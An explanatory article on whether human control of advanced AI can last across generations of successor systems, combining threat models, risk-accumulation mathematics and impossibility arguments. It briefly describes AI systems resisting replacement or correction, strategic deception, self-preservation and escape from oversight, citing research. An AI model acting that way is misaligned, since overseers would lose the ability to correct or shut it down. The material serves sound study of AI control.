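# Can human control of advanced AI be made to last forever?

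## What permanent control of AI would require

The AI control problem is how people can use artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves and still stay in charge of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined it similarly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and called it the fundamental problem of AI safety.

Permanent human control of AI would have to extend beyond the first system to surpass its makers. Competing developers keep improving and replacing their systems, and they increasingly use them to build the next ones. Control would therefore have to carry over from each system to its replacement and hold at every developer, which is a much larger task than controlling one powerful system for a year.

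### Basic terms

People control an AI system if they can direct, correct, restrict or shut it down, whatever the system would prefer. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what people want from it. Containment means the technical and institutional barriers that limit what a system can reach or do, such as a sealed computing environment with no internet connection.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, and developers might also keep a misaligned system under control with strong enough safety measures. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system. The claim about aligned systems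 needs a qualification over long periods, because developers change their minds and new people replace them. An aligned system then stays controllable only if its aims include accepting later corrections.

Control also comes in degrees. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for a command, because the passenger could use a workout. The passenger and the car are never in conflict, but under delegated control the passenger decides very little. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose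 human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system at least partly designed or trained. For example, if a company has one model write the training code for the next model and grade its answers, the next model is a successor of the first. A generation is one step from a system to the successor that replaces it. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each successor is more capable than the system before it and helps design or train the next one. The first mover is the company, state or coalition that first has AI far more capable than people.

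### The argument in premises

With these terms the case for treating control as a permanent task runs as follows.

1. People will go on improving advanced AI systems and replacing them with better ones. (Empirical: a forecast.)
2. AI systems will do much of the work of building their own replacements. (Empirical: partly true already, partly a forecast.)
3. People would be unable to reverse some losses of control. (Empirical: a claim about causes.)
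4. Other companies and states will later reach the first mover's level of capability, unless somebody stops them. (Empirical: a forecast.)
5. Control of AI is permanent only if people never lose it irreversibly, to any system, whoever built that system. (Definitional.)

A first mover who controls the first superintelligence has therefore not yet achieved permanent control, because control must also hold for every later system and every builder. This conclusion is about the size of the task, and someone who accepts all five premises can still think the task feasible. The standard is severe, however, because even a small chance of failure in each generation adds up over many generations.

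The forecast that AI will keep improving rests on commercial and strategic incentives, and people could make this premise false more directly than the others, by deciding to stop. The claim about AI building AI already has some support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight. Human operators may therefore struggle to verify that oversight. Such a developer depends on one AI system to build its successor and perhaps on another to inspect it, and a fault that both share could pass undetected into the successor.

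Some definitions of loss of control assume that it is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as having "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people cede control passively. Loss of control in these senses is hard to reverse by definition, so the question is whether it can happen. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) usefully separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Only the impossible cases support the third premise. They need not involve extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position with no means of changing it. This would be an example of lock-in, a state in which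 some feature of civilisation can no longer change.

The usual reason for expecting some losses of control to be irreversible comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Bostrom holds that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Direct evidence is thinner. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, well behind the current frontier, and none transferred convincingly to real deployments. Better evidence may be hard to get because no responsible laboratory would run a realistic test of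 whether an AI system can permanently escape human control. The weakness of the current evidence is therefore poor grounds for reassurance.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide loss of control into deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded cases, which people can contain only with great difficulty; and strict cases, which are permanent. They argue that once AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a bounded or strict case, society has to prevent that outcome indefinitely. Each change in a system's capabilities, permissions or surroundings renews the risk. Solving alignment would not end this, since an aligned system can still malfunction in ways nobody foresaw. Stix and colleagues do think that people could in theory keep preventing loss of control with enough layers of defence.

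Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Once a developer releases the weights, they spread across borders, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. This is good evidence that rivals catch up under present conditions, but weaker evidence about what happens after recursive self-improvement begins. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a small initial lead might then compound into a much larger one. Some writers expect this to produce a decisive strategic advantage, where one country could get its way across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, and add that other governments might expect it to be temporary. This disagreement is why the fourth premise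 contains an "unless".

Most of the current dispute is over the empirical premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break the arguments in hundreds of podcast conversations into premises classified by type, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For instance, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether having many well-behaved AI systems in use could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

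LeCun accepts something close to the premise about rivals. He expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, and finds this reassuring because no single actor could then keep a decisive advantage. In the argument for permanent control, the same spread is dangerous because every new builder is another chance of failure. Which view is right depends on whether a failure can be reversed. People could tolerate some failures if other AI systems can contain one that has gone wrong, since more builders would then mean more defenders. But if a single failure can be final, extra defenders help only when they act in time.

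### Bostrom, Yampolskiy and Suleyman

One way of dealing with rivals is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. The concept is broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else might qualify.

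Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A group with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, and the resulting singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. But if it failed, the failure would affect everyone. When a single state adopts ruinous policies today, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its citizens a better example, but a bad singleton would face none of these checks.

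Of the five premises, a singleton removes only the one about rivals. It would still improve and replace its own AI systems, or have AI do so, and it would have to keep control each time. A singleton that is itself a superintelligent machine comes closest to avoiding this problem, but then the question is whether the machine stays friendly as it changes.

In a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Roman Yampolskiy likened controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might manage well with several more generations of a model, but the systems would keep learning, start to modify themselves and encounter malicious people. A hacking victim can get a new password, but an existential risk allows no second attempt, he argued, so the software would have to be free of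 bugs on the first try and stay that way for a century or more. He granted that defenders could keep up for a while, but not indefinitely. In September 2026, he repeated the comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification and concluded that a pause in development is not enough and that governments should permanently ban general superintelligence.

Permanent control requires avoiding every irreversible failure. Most bugs don't cause such failures, so the argument doesn't need to demand zero bugs. When the interviewer, Lex Fridman, raised a similar objection, Yampolskiy replied that today's failures do limited damage only because today's systems have limited power. That is a fair point about how much damage a failure could do, but it leaves open how often a failure in a powerful system would be irreversible.

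The comparison with physics is looser. *Designing for perpetual control*, an online essay, develops it by imagining a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps changing itself in response to the world. A motion machine runs down as it loses energy to its surroundings. The learning machine would keep running, but its interactions with the world would gradually change it until it no longer ran as its makers intended. If only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe, it will eventually leave them. That argument depends heavily on whether so few paths are safe, and on whether the changes are random or someone directs them. A perpetual motion machine by definition takes in no energy from outside, but people can keep inspecting and repairing an AI system, much as they maintain a dam. Maintenance works only while people understand what they are repairing, however, and Yampolskiy expects the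 gap in ability between people and AI to become too wide for that. The comparison therefore conveys how much permanent control demands, but the claim that such control is impossible has to rest on his separate impossibility arguments.

In late 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, asked in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* how people could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. By "contain" he means secure and control the system, and by "align" he means make it care enough about humans not to harm them. He writes that because such a system could continuously improve itself, people would have to do both "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity" (Suleyman, 2025).

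Yampolskiy focuses on the succession of AI systems, while Suleyman gives equal weight to the number of builders. Every commercial laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part at all times, and someone would still have to deal with bad actors and amateurs working in garages. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met in industry, safety research or policy has a reassuring answer, and he invites rebuttals. As an executive with a product to promote, he has reasons to present rival approaches as dangerous, and he goes on to propose that Microsoft build more restricted, domain-specific systems instead. But his admission that no developer has an answer also applies to his own company.

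### Whose control, and of what

Suleyman uses "we" to mean AI laboratories and then, within a few lines, all of humanity. This shift is common, and it obscures whose control is meant to last.

One form of permanent control is control by the first mover, in which a company or state keeps the ability to direct and shut down its AI systems, generation after generation, and stops others from building systems that nobody controls. This could go badly for everyone else even if no AI ever escapes, since a dictatorship with perfectly obedient AI systems would meet the definition.

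Control by humanity also requires that people at large, through institutions they can still change, decide what AI systems may do and who may operate them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of concern, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Uuk and colleagues, for example, define loss of control from the developer's point of view, so a developer who used obedient AI to seize power would not have lost control under their definition.

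AI systems could also keep people safe without human control, protecting them even though they can no longer correct the systems. Bostrom's friendly superintelligent machine could do this. Yampolskiy counts this arrangement among the bad outcomes and compares the people in it to animals in a zoo. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about, such as a dependable food supply, without directly controlling AI, but they also require that people be able to reset their goals. If a machine fed and sheltered everybody but refused any change of plan, people would not have control under this definition or under the stricter one that includes shutdown.

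A reader commenting on *Designing for perpetual control* argues that less intelligent beings cannot keep control of much more intelligent ones for long, so it is more useful to ask whether a society of superintelligent systems could govern itself without destroying itself and everything around it. Humanity faces a similar question about its own technology. Anyone who takes this view has given up on human control and needs another reason to expect the systems to look after people.

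### Casper's five requirements

Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, had earlier drawn up a list of what it would take to end the period of danger. Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, uses TAI for transformative AI, powerful enough to do catastrophic things, and "TAI regime" for whatever set of actors controls it, whether human institutions, AI institutions or both. Five things need to be true of the regime:

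- Exclusivity: it shuts out anyone who would cause havoc with the technology.
- Benevolence: it tries to secure a good and stable future instead of pursuing malicious or short-sighted goals.
- Stability: it lasts, without falling to a rival or decaying into something worse.
- Alignment: it gives its AI the right objectives and makes sure that the AI really pursues them.
- Resilience: it can respond to disasters and survive them.

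Casper thinks each of these may be hard to achieve. Competing groups tend to reach the same breakthrough at about the same time. He counts five companies that released similar image or video generators between April and November of a single year. Great wealth does not reliably make people benevolent. On stability, his example of the longest-lasting continuous government is the Republic of Venice, which survived for 1,100 years but changed a good deal in that time. He is less strict about resilience, which he calls "really nice to have". It can limit the damage from recoverable failures but cannot help after an irreversible one.

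The requirements also conflict with each other. The more effectively a regime excludes outsiders, the fewer people remain who could correct it if it stopped being benevolent. A regime that lets AI build successors would also have to meet the alignment requirement again with each generation.

Alignment research addresses only one of the five, and Casper concludes that avoiding perpetual risk is largely a matter of AI governance. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the governance problem is specific to AI. He argued that if future technologies make irreversible destruction ever easier, the problem is how to govern the world at all, and controlling AI is not the only way to address it, nor necessarily the main one. In his view, solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and political institutions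 might change a great deal in that time. Casper replied that many of the available measures are nonetheless specific to AI, and perhaps neglected.

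## How low the risk of losing control must be

Small risks of losing control add up over many AI generations, but whether they make failure certain depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next.

The hazard of a generation is the chance that people lose control for good during it, if they still had control when it began. Write p₁ for the hazard of the first generation, p₂ for the second, and so on. People keep control through generation i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the probability S(n) that control survives n generations is a product:

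S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The formula holds even if the generations aren't independent, because each hazard is the probability of losing control in one generation given that control has lasted until then. For example, if developers keep reusing a flawed training method, the flaw raises several hazards at once.

### When control can last forever

S(n) approaches a limit above zero only if the hazards have a finite sum. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), S(n) is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, this upper bound approaches zero, and so does S(n).

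A finite sum is also enough to give people some chance of keeping control forever, provided that no generation is certain to fail. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some generation onwards add up to less than 1. The chance of at least one failure among those generations cannot exceed that total, so people have some chance of getting through all of them. They also have some chance of getting through the finite number of earlier generations. The chance of keeping control forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

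The table gives the chance that control survives under four patterns of hazard.

| Hazard per generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 1 million | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% every time | 99% | 90% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the generation's number | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 5%, halving every time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

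If the risk of losing control is 1% in every generation, the chance of still having control halves every 69 generations. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the risks add up to 10%, and control has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

The pattern of 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on lies in between. These hazards shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so control is certain to fail eventually. However, it would take roughly 10³⁰ generations for the chance that control has survived to fall to one half. At one generation per second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. In practice, the sum of the hazards over the next few thousand generations matters more than whether the sum over all generations is finite.

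A risk that never falls below some fixed level above zero makes failure certain, but it is wrong to claim this of every risk. Eubanks (2008) works out why in *Survival Strategies*, a paper about how anything from a hard drive's data to a civilisation might last. With a constant chance of dying each year, the chance of surviving forever is zero. But if the danger shrinks fast enough, an infinite future can carry no more risk than a few years at the starting level. Eubanks calls this equivalent number of years the "years at risk". If the danger halves each generation, surviving forever is about as likely as surviving two generations at the starting level.

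Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) locate the boundary more exactly in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the hazard summed over all time is still infinite, but if it falls as any faster power of t, the sum is finite. They also show that a slowly growing number of backups can make the sum finite, unless a danger that threatens all the copies at once never diminishes.

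Anyone who thinks failure is inevitable therefore has to argue that something keeps the hazard of losing control of AI from shrinking fast enough, though nothing above shows that the hazard can fall.

A first mover could also use the sum as a budget. If it accepts a 10% chance of ever losing control, it can divide that 10% among all future generations and refuse to build any system whose risk exceeds its share. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to populations of AI systems that reproduce. In its model, the existing stock of unsafe systems shrinks by a fixed proportion each generation while new ones keep appearing. If the expected number of new ones, summed over all generations, is finite, then the total expected harm is also finite, which limits the chance that human interests ever fall below a set threshold. It is much harder to show that a new system stays within such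 a budget than to set one.

### Faster generations

How quickly a 1% risk of losing control per generation adds up depends on how long a generation lasts. At that risk, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 69 generations, which takes about 35 years at two generations a year and under six years at twelve.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calculates this risk over one human generation. If that period spans M generations of AI and each has a failure chance p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If a human generation is 25 years and p is 1%, the chance is about 40% with two AI generations a year and 95% with twelve.

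In that model, though, people who don't depend on AI survive the failures. Frequent failures make such independence worthwhile, and it helps people keep AI compliant. In one worked example, this takes at least 13 AI generations per human generation if each AI generation has a 1% chance of failure, and at least 64 if the chance is 0.2%. The benefit disappears if the first failure is irreversible.

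These figures also assume that a generation is equally dangerous however short it is. A monthly update may change a system much less than a yearly one, so the hazard per generation could fall as generations get shorter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models irreversible loss of human control, separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. A state hazard of 1% a month gives an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

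The futures researcher Anders Sandberg had drawn the same distinction for risks to humanity as a whole. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) plots the chance that humanity is still alive against time, as actuaries do for individuals. On a logarithmic scale, a constant state risk appears as a straight line sloping downwards, and a one-off transition risk as a sudden drop.

Sandberg concludes that people should reduce ongoing risks as early as possible. Suppose control has a 1% chance of failing in each of 100 generations. Halving that risk from the start raises the chance that control lasts through all 100 generations from 37% to 61%. Removing the risk completely, but only from generation 51 onward, also gives 61%.

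If a transition is equally risky whenever it happens and leaves the ongoing risk unchanged, its date makes no difference to long-run survival, so people might as well put it off indefinitely. A risky transition that reduces the ongoing risk should happen early, unless waiting makes the transition safer. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about that exception, since more safety research could make the same transition less dangerous later.

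### A ceiling on AI progress

Physics or cost might limit how capable AI can become, in which case people would only have to keep control through a finite number of generations. If the risk of losing control were 1% in each generation, they would have an 82% chance of keeping it through 20 generations and a 61% chance through 50.

But they would still have to control the final systems. If those systems carry a state hazard of 0.1% a year, the 82% falls to 30% over the next thousand years.

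In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of permanently halting technological development depends on where the risk comes from. Their paper is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, but the same mathematics applies to losing control of AI. If existing technology is dangerous, a halt at any level of technology leaves a constant risk above zero each year, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the danger comes only from developing new technology, a complete halt is safest.

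A ceiling on AI capabilities helps most if it is low. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), uses "technical plateau" for the case where scientific barriers stop AI before it becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. They doubt that people can rely on this, because AI systems may learn to improve AI systems, and millions of merely human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough. Known obstacles, such as a shortage of human-written training data, may slow progress for decades, but the paper's question covers the next few thousand years.

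### Losses that people can reverse

The survival product counts only permanent losses of control. Suppose people have a 1% chance of losing control in each generation when they have it, and a 50% chance of regaining it in each generation after they lose it. They would then repeatedly lose and regain control, and in the long run would have it about 98% of the time (0.5 divided by 0.51).

Now suppose that only one loss in a hundred is final and the rest can be repaired. The hazard of a final loss is then 0.01% per generation instead of 1%, and the half-life rises from 69 generations to about 7,000. Even with repair, control can be permanent only if this hazard keeps falling, either because losses become rarer or because a smaller share of them are final.

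Casper gives reasons to think repair is possible. Gaining influence over the world is hard for people, companies and countries, and would probably be hard for AI systems too, so a fair amount of time might pass between the creation of a dangerous system and human extinction. Governments could use that time if they had the power to detect and respond quickly to reckless firms, or to trigger emergency switches for global finance or the internet. Repair is most plausible for systems not far above human ability. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes, which would prevent people from replacing it, might leave them no chance to make repairs.

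Recovery also takes time. Sandberg notes that a population still rebuilding after one disaster is more vulnerable to the next, and that a run of bad conditions can last longer than rebuilding takes. Short AI generations would make this worse, because several new systems could arrive while people were still dealing with the last failure.

### Uncertainty about the hazard

Nobody knows how high the risk of losing control is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about it, and called for research to estimate how likely the most promising control strategies are to succeed. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers that risk.

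Because the hazard is uncertain, its average can't be treated as a constant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first mover's methods have a hazard of zero and an 80% chance that they have a hazard of 5% in every generation. Control then has a 20% chance of lasting forever. The average hazard at the start is 4%, but a constant hazard of 4% would make control certain to fail eventually.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the control methods are completely safe and an 80% chance that they carry a 5% risk of losing control in each generation. The estimated risk for the next generation is then 4%. Control lasts for 50 generations in only about 8% of the cases with a 5% risk, so if it has survived that long, the probability that the methods are completely safe rises to about 76%, and the estimated risk for the next generation falls to 1.2%. The methods themselves have not become safer, so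 a first mover would be mistaken to attribute this fall to its improving safety work.

The same problem arises in research on the reliability of AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent working on a long task has a constant chance of failing in each minute, measured by how long a person would need for the task. If so, each agent would have a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes.

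A year later Ord withdrew the hypothesis, because hazards seemed to decline as a task went on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, produces the same apparent decline. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by running an agent on the same task many times, but they cannot rerun the history of AI development, so a long period without disaster would be much harder to interpret.

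A good record also rules out less risk than one might expect. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) estimates the danger from natural causes, such as asteroids, from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. It concludes that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. If the yearly chance were one in 87,000, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long.

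The same reasoning gives much weaker results for AI. If each generation of AI systems carried a nearly 6% risk of losing control, people would still have a 5% chance of getting through 50 generations safely. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% per generation with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 safe generations. Even that assumes the risk doesn't rise over time, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI systems that become more capable with each generation.

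### The dispute over a "time of perils"

People already disagree about whether the hazards will fall for existential risk in general. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to manage it. Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, hopes that humanity will grow out of this period by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity.

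*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, shows how much depends on this hope. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk instead drops to 0.1% after two centuries, the same reduction is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is again worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

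A commenter on Thorstad's earlier forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objected that these models assume a constant risk even after the dangerous period, which guarantees eventual extinction. This is a fair criticism of the models as forecasts, because the risk might keep falling. But those who expect it to fall still have to explain why, and Thorstad finds their explanations weak. Uniting the world's nations, for instance, would give decision-makers at most about 20 times as many people to protect, far too small a change to produce the necessary drop in risk. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled Earth.

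Thorstad takes more seriously an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020 and later developed with Philip Trammell. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Better technology raises the hazard but also makes people richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls.

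Humanity can survive in the long run only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as consumption grows. At the borderline rate of decline, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls inversely with time, and catastrophe is still certain eventually. With standard economic assumptions and a current risk of 0.1% a year, the risk starts to fall after about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years, that chance rises by 0.7 percentage points because people spend less time in the dangerous period.

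Thorstad criticized the 2020 version, arguing that the main risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Thorstad added that real societies don't spend the optimal amount on safety, partly because each country would rather let others pay.

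The later model makes technology a direct source of risk, which deals with the first point. It still has a single planner who chooses the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe enough policy failures could reverse their results. They also assume that a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Without that assumption, people would have to give up nearly everything they consume to avoid catastrophe. For AI, the assumption holds only if some amount of spending on oversight could offset the dangers of a much more capable system.

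*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a less favourable case, in which transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. Faster growth then raises the hazard. In one version, the hazard climbs steadily as consumption grows exponentially, and in another it levels off at a maximum. Permanent survival is impossible in both versions. Together, the two papers suggest that growth makes people safer only if somebody spends enough of the added wealth on safety.

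Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *time of perils*, relies on it heavily. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and because AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This may be a good reason to expect less risk from war or pandemics, but it is a circular argument for permanent control of AI, because the AI police would have to stay under control for those billions of years.

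### Relying on oversight for thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues apply the idea of accumulating risk to AI. In the survival story they call oversight, powerful AI systems exist and some have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to keep working for a few thousand years.

The argument starts from the premise that safety measures depend on fallible "bottlenecks", such as a human supervisor who can miss something or a shutdown switch that can fail. Keeping control for thousands of years therefore requires an extremely low risk of failure. For a 90% chance of control lasting 3,000 years, the risk of losing it would have to average about one in 28,000 a year, or one in 57,000 per generation if there are two a year.

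As AI becomes more capable, it could help improve safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and capability will not always advance at the same pace. From time to time, a new capability will appear that existing safeguards cannot handle, and enough of these dangerous periods will eventually destroy humanity, even if the risk between them is almost zero.

This argument depends on how often dangerous periods come and whether they become milder. If one generation in 20 carries a 5% risk of losing control and the others carry none, control has only an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 generations. But if the 5% risk occurs only in generations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, control has about a 70% chance of surviving a million generations. So control could last the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider if dangerous periods become rare enough, but they would also have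 to become milder for it to last forever.

Their remaining argument gives a reason to expect neither. If AI systems are safe, developers will make them more powerful, and may give up a little control for a large gain in power. The new risks they take would then offset each improvement in safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner instead spends more on safety as society grows richer. A single authority that cared about the long term might behave like that planner. Competing developers are more likely to behave as Cappelen and colleagues expect, because a cautious developer bears the full burden of its restraint but shares the benefit with everyone.

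Oversight is the last of four protections that Cappelen and colleagues consider, after a technical plateau, a ban on dangerous research, and alignment. They calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed by multiplying the chances that each protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6%; if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The 50% and 10% figures are illustrative.

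The resulting figures also understate the risk of losing human control, because Cappelen and colleagues count only extinction, a drastic long-term fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI systems rule humanity but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, even though humans would have lost control in that case too.

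## Whether permanent control is provably impossible

Permanent control of AI is mathematically possible if the risk of losing it shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next. Some researchers still argue that it is impossible because of limits on what computers can check, what people can understand, or what any controller can correct.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, on what a proof of impossibility would have to show. It would have to show either that no AI can keep its goals knowably stable when it modifies or copies itself, or that nobody can knowably tie those goals to the results its programmers want. In both cases, it would have to show that the total chance of failure cannot be kept low over many rounds of self-modification. The proof would also have to cover every possible design,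 because a single design that worked would refute it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any computer program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written such a program, H. They could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts halting, and halts if H predicts running forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no such program can exist.

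In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. A program's behaviour here means which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never outputs a launch code" is one such property. Rice's result doesn't cover a program's length, which anyone can measure by counting.

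### A harm-checker would solve the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these results to AI. They imagine a perfect checker that takes any program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm people. A control system would block the program if so and run it if not. They then show that such a checker would solve the halting problem:

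1. Take any program T and input I, where somebody wants to know whether T halts.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Give HaltHarm to the checker without running it.
4. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts, so the checker's verdict on harm also settles whether T halts.

No program can settle that in general, so the perfect checker cannot exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, and that it could harm people in at least one way.

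The checker in this proof must judge every program correctly and let every harmless one run. The theorem does not rule out a checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, though such a checker will also block some harmless programs. A first mover might accept that. Rejecting nine safe successors for every one it builds would slow its progress without reducing its control.

Alfonseca and colleagues also draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They write that people would, at best, face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Such an error rate is compatible with permanent control. If people could make it as small as they liked, they could halve it in every generation, and the total risk would stay below twice the first generation's.

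The most direct reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER points out that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI not to run arbitrary programs, even if it were able to. CSER grants that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy, who thinks that control is impossible, also treats the theorem as covering only arbitrary programs.

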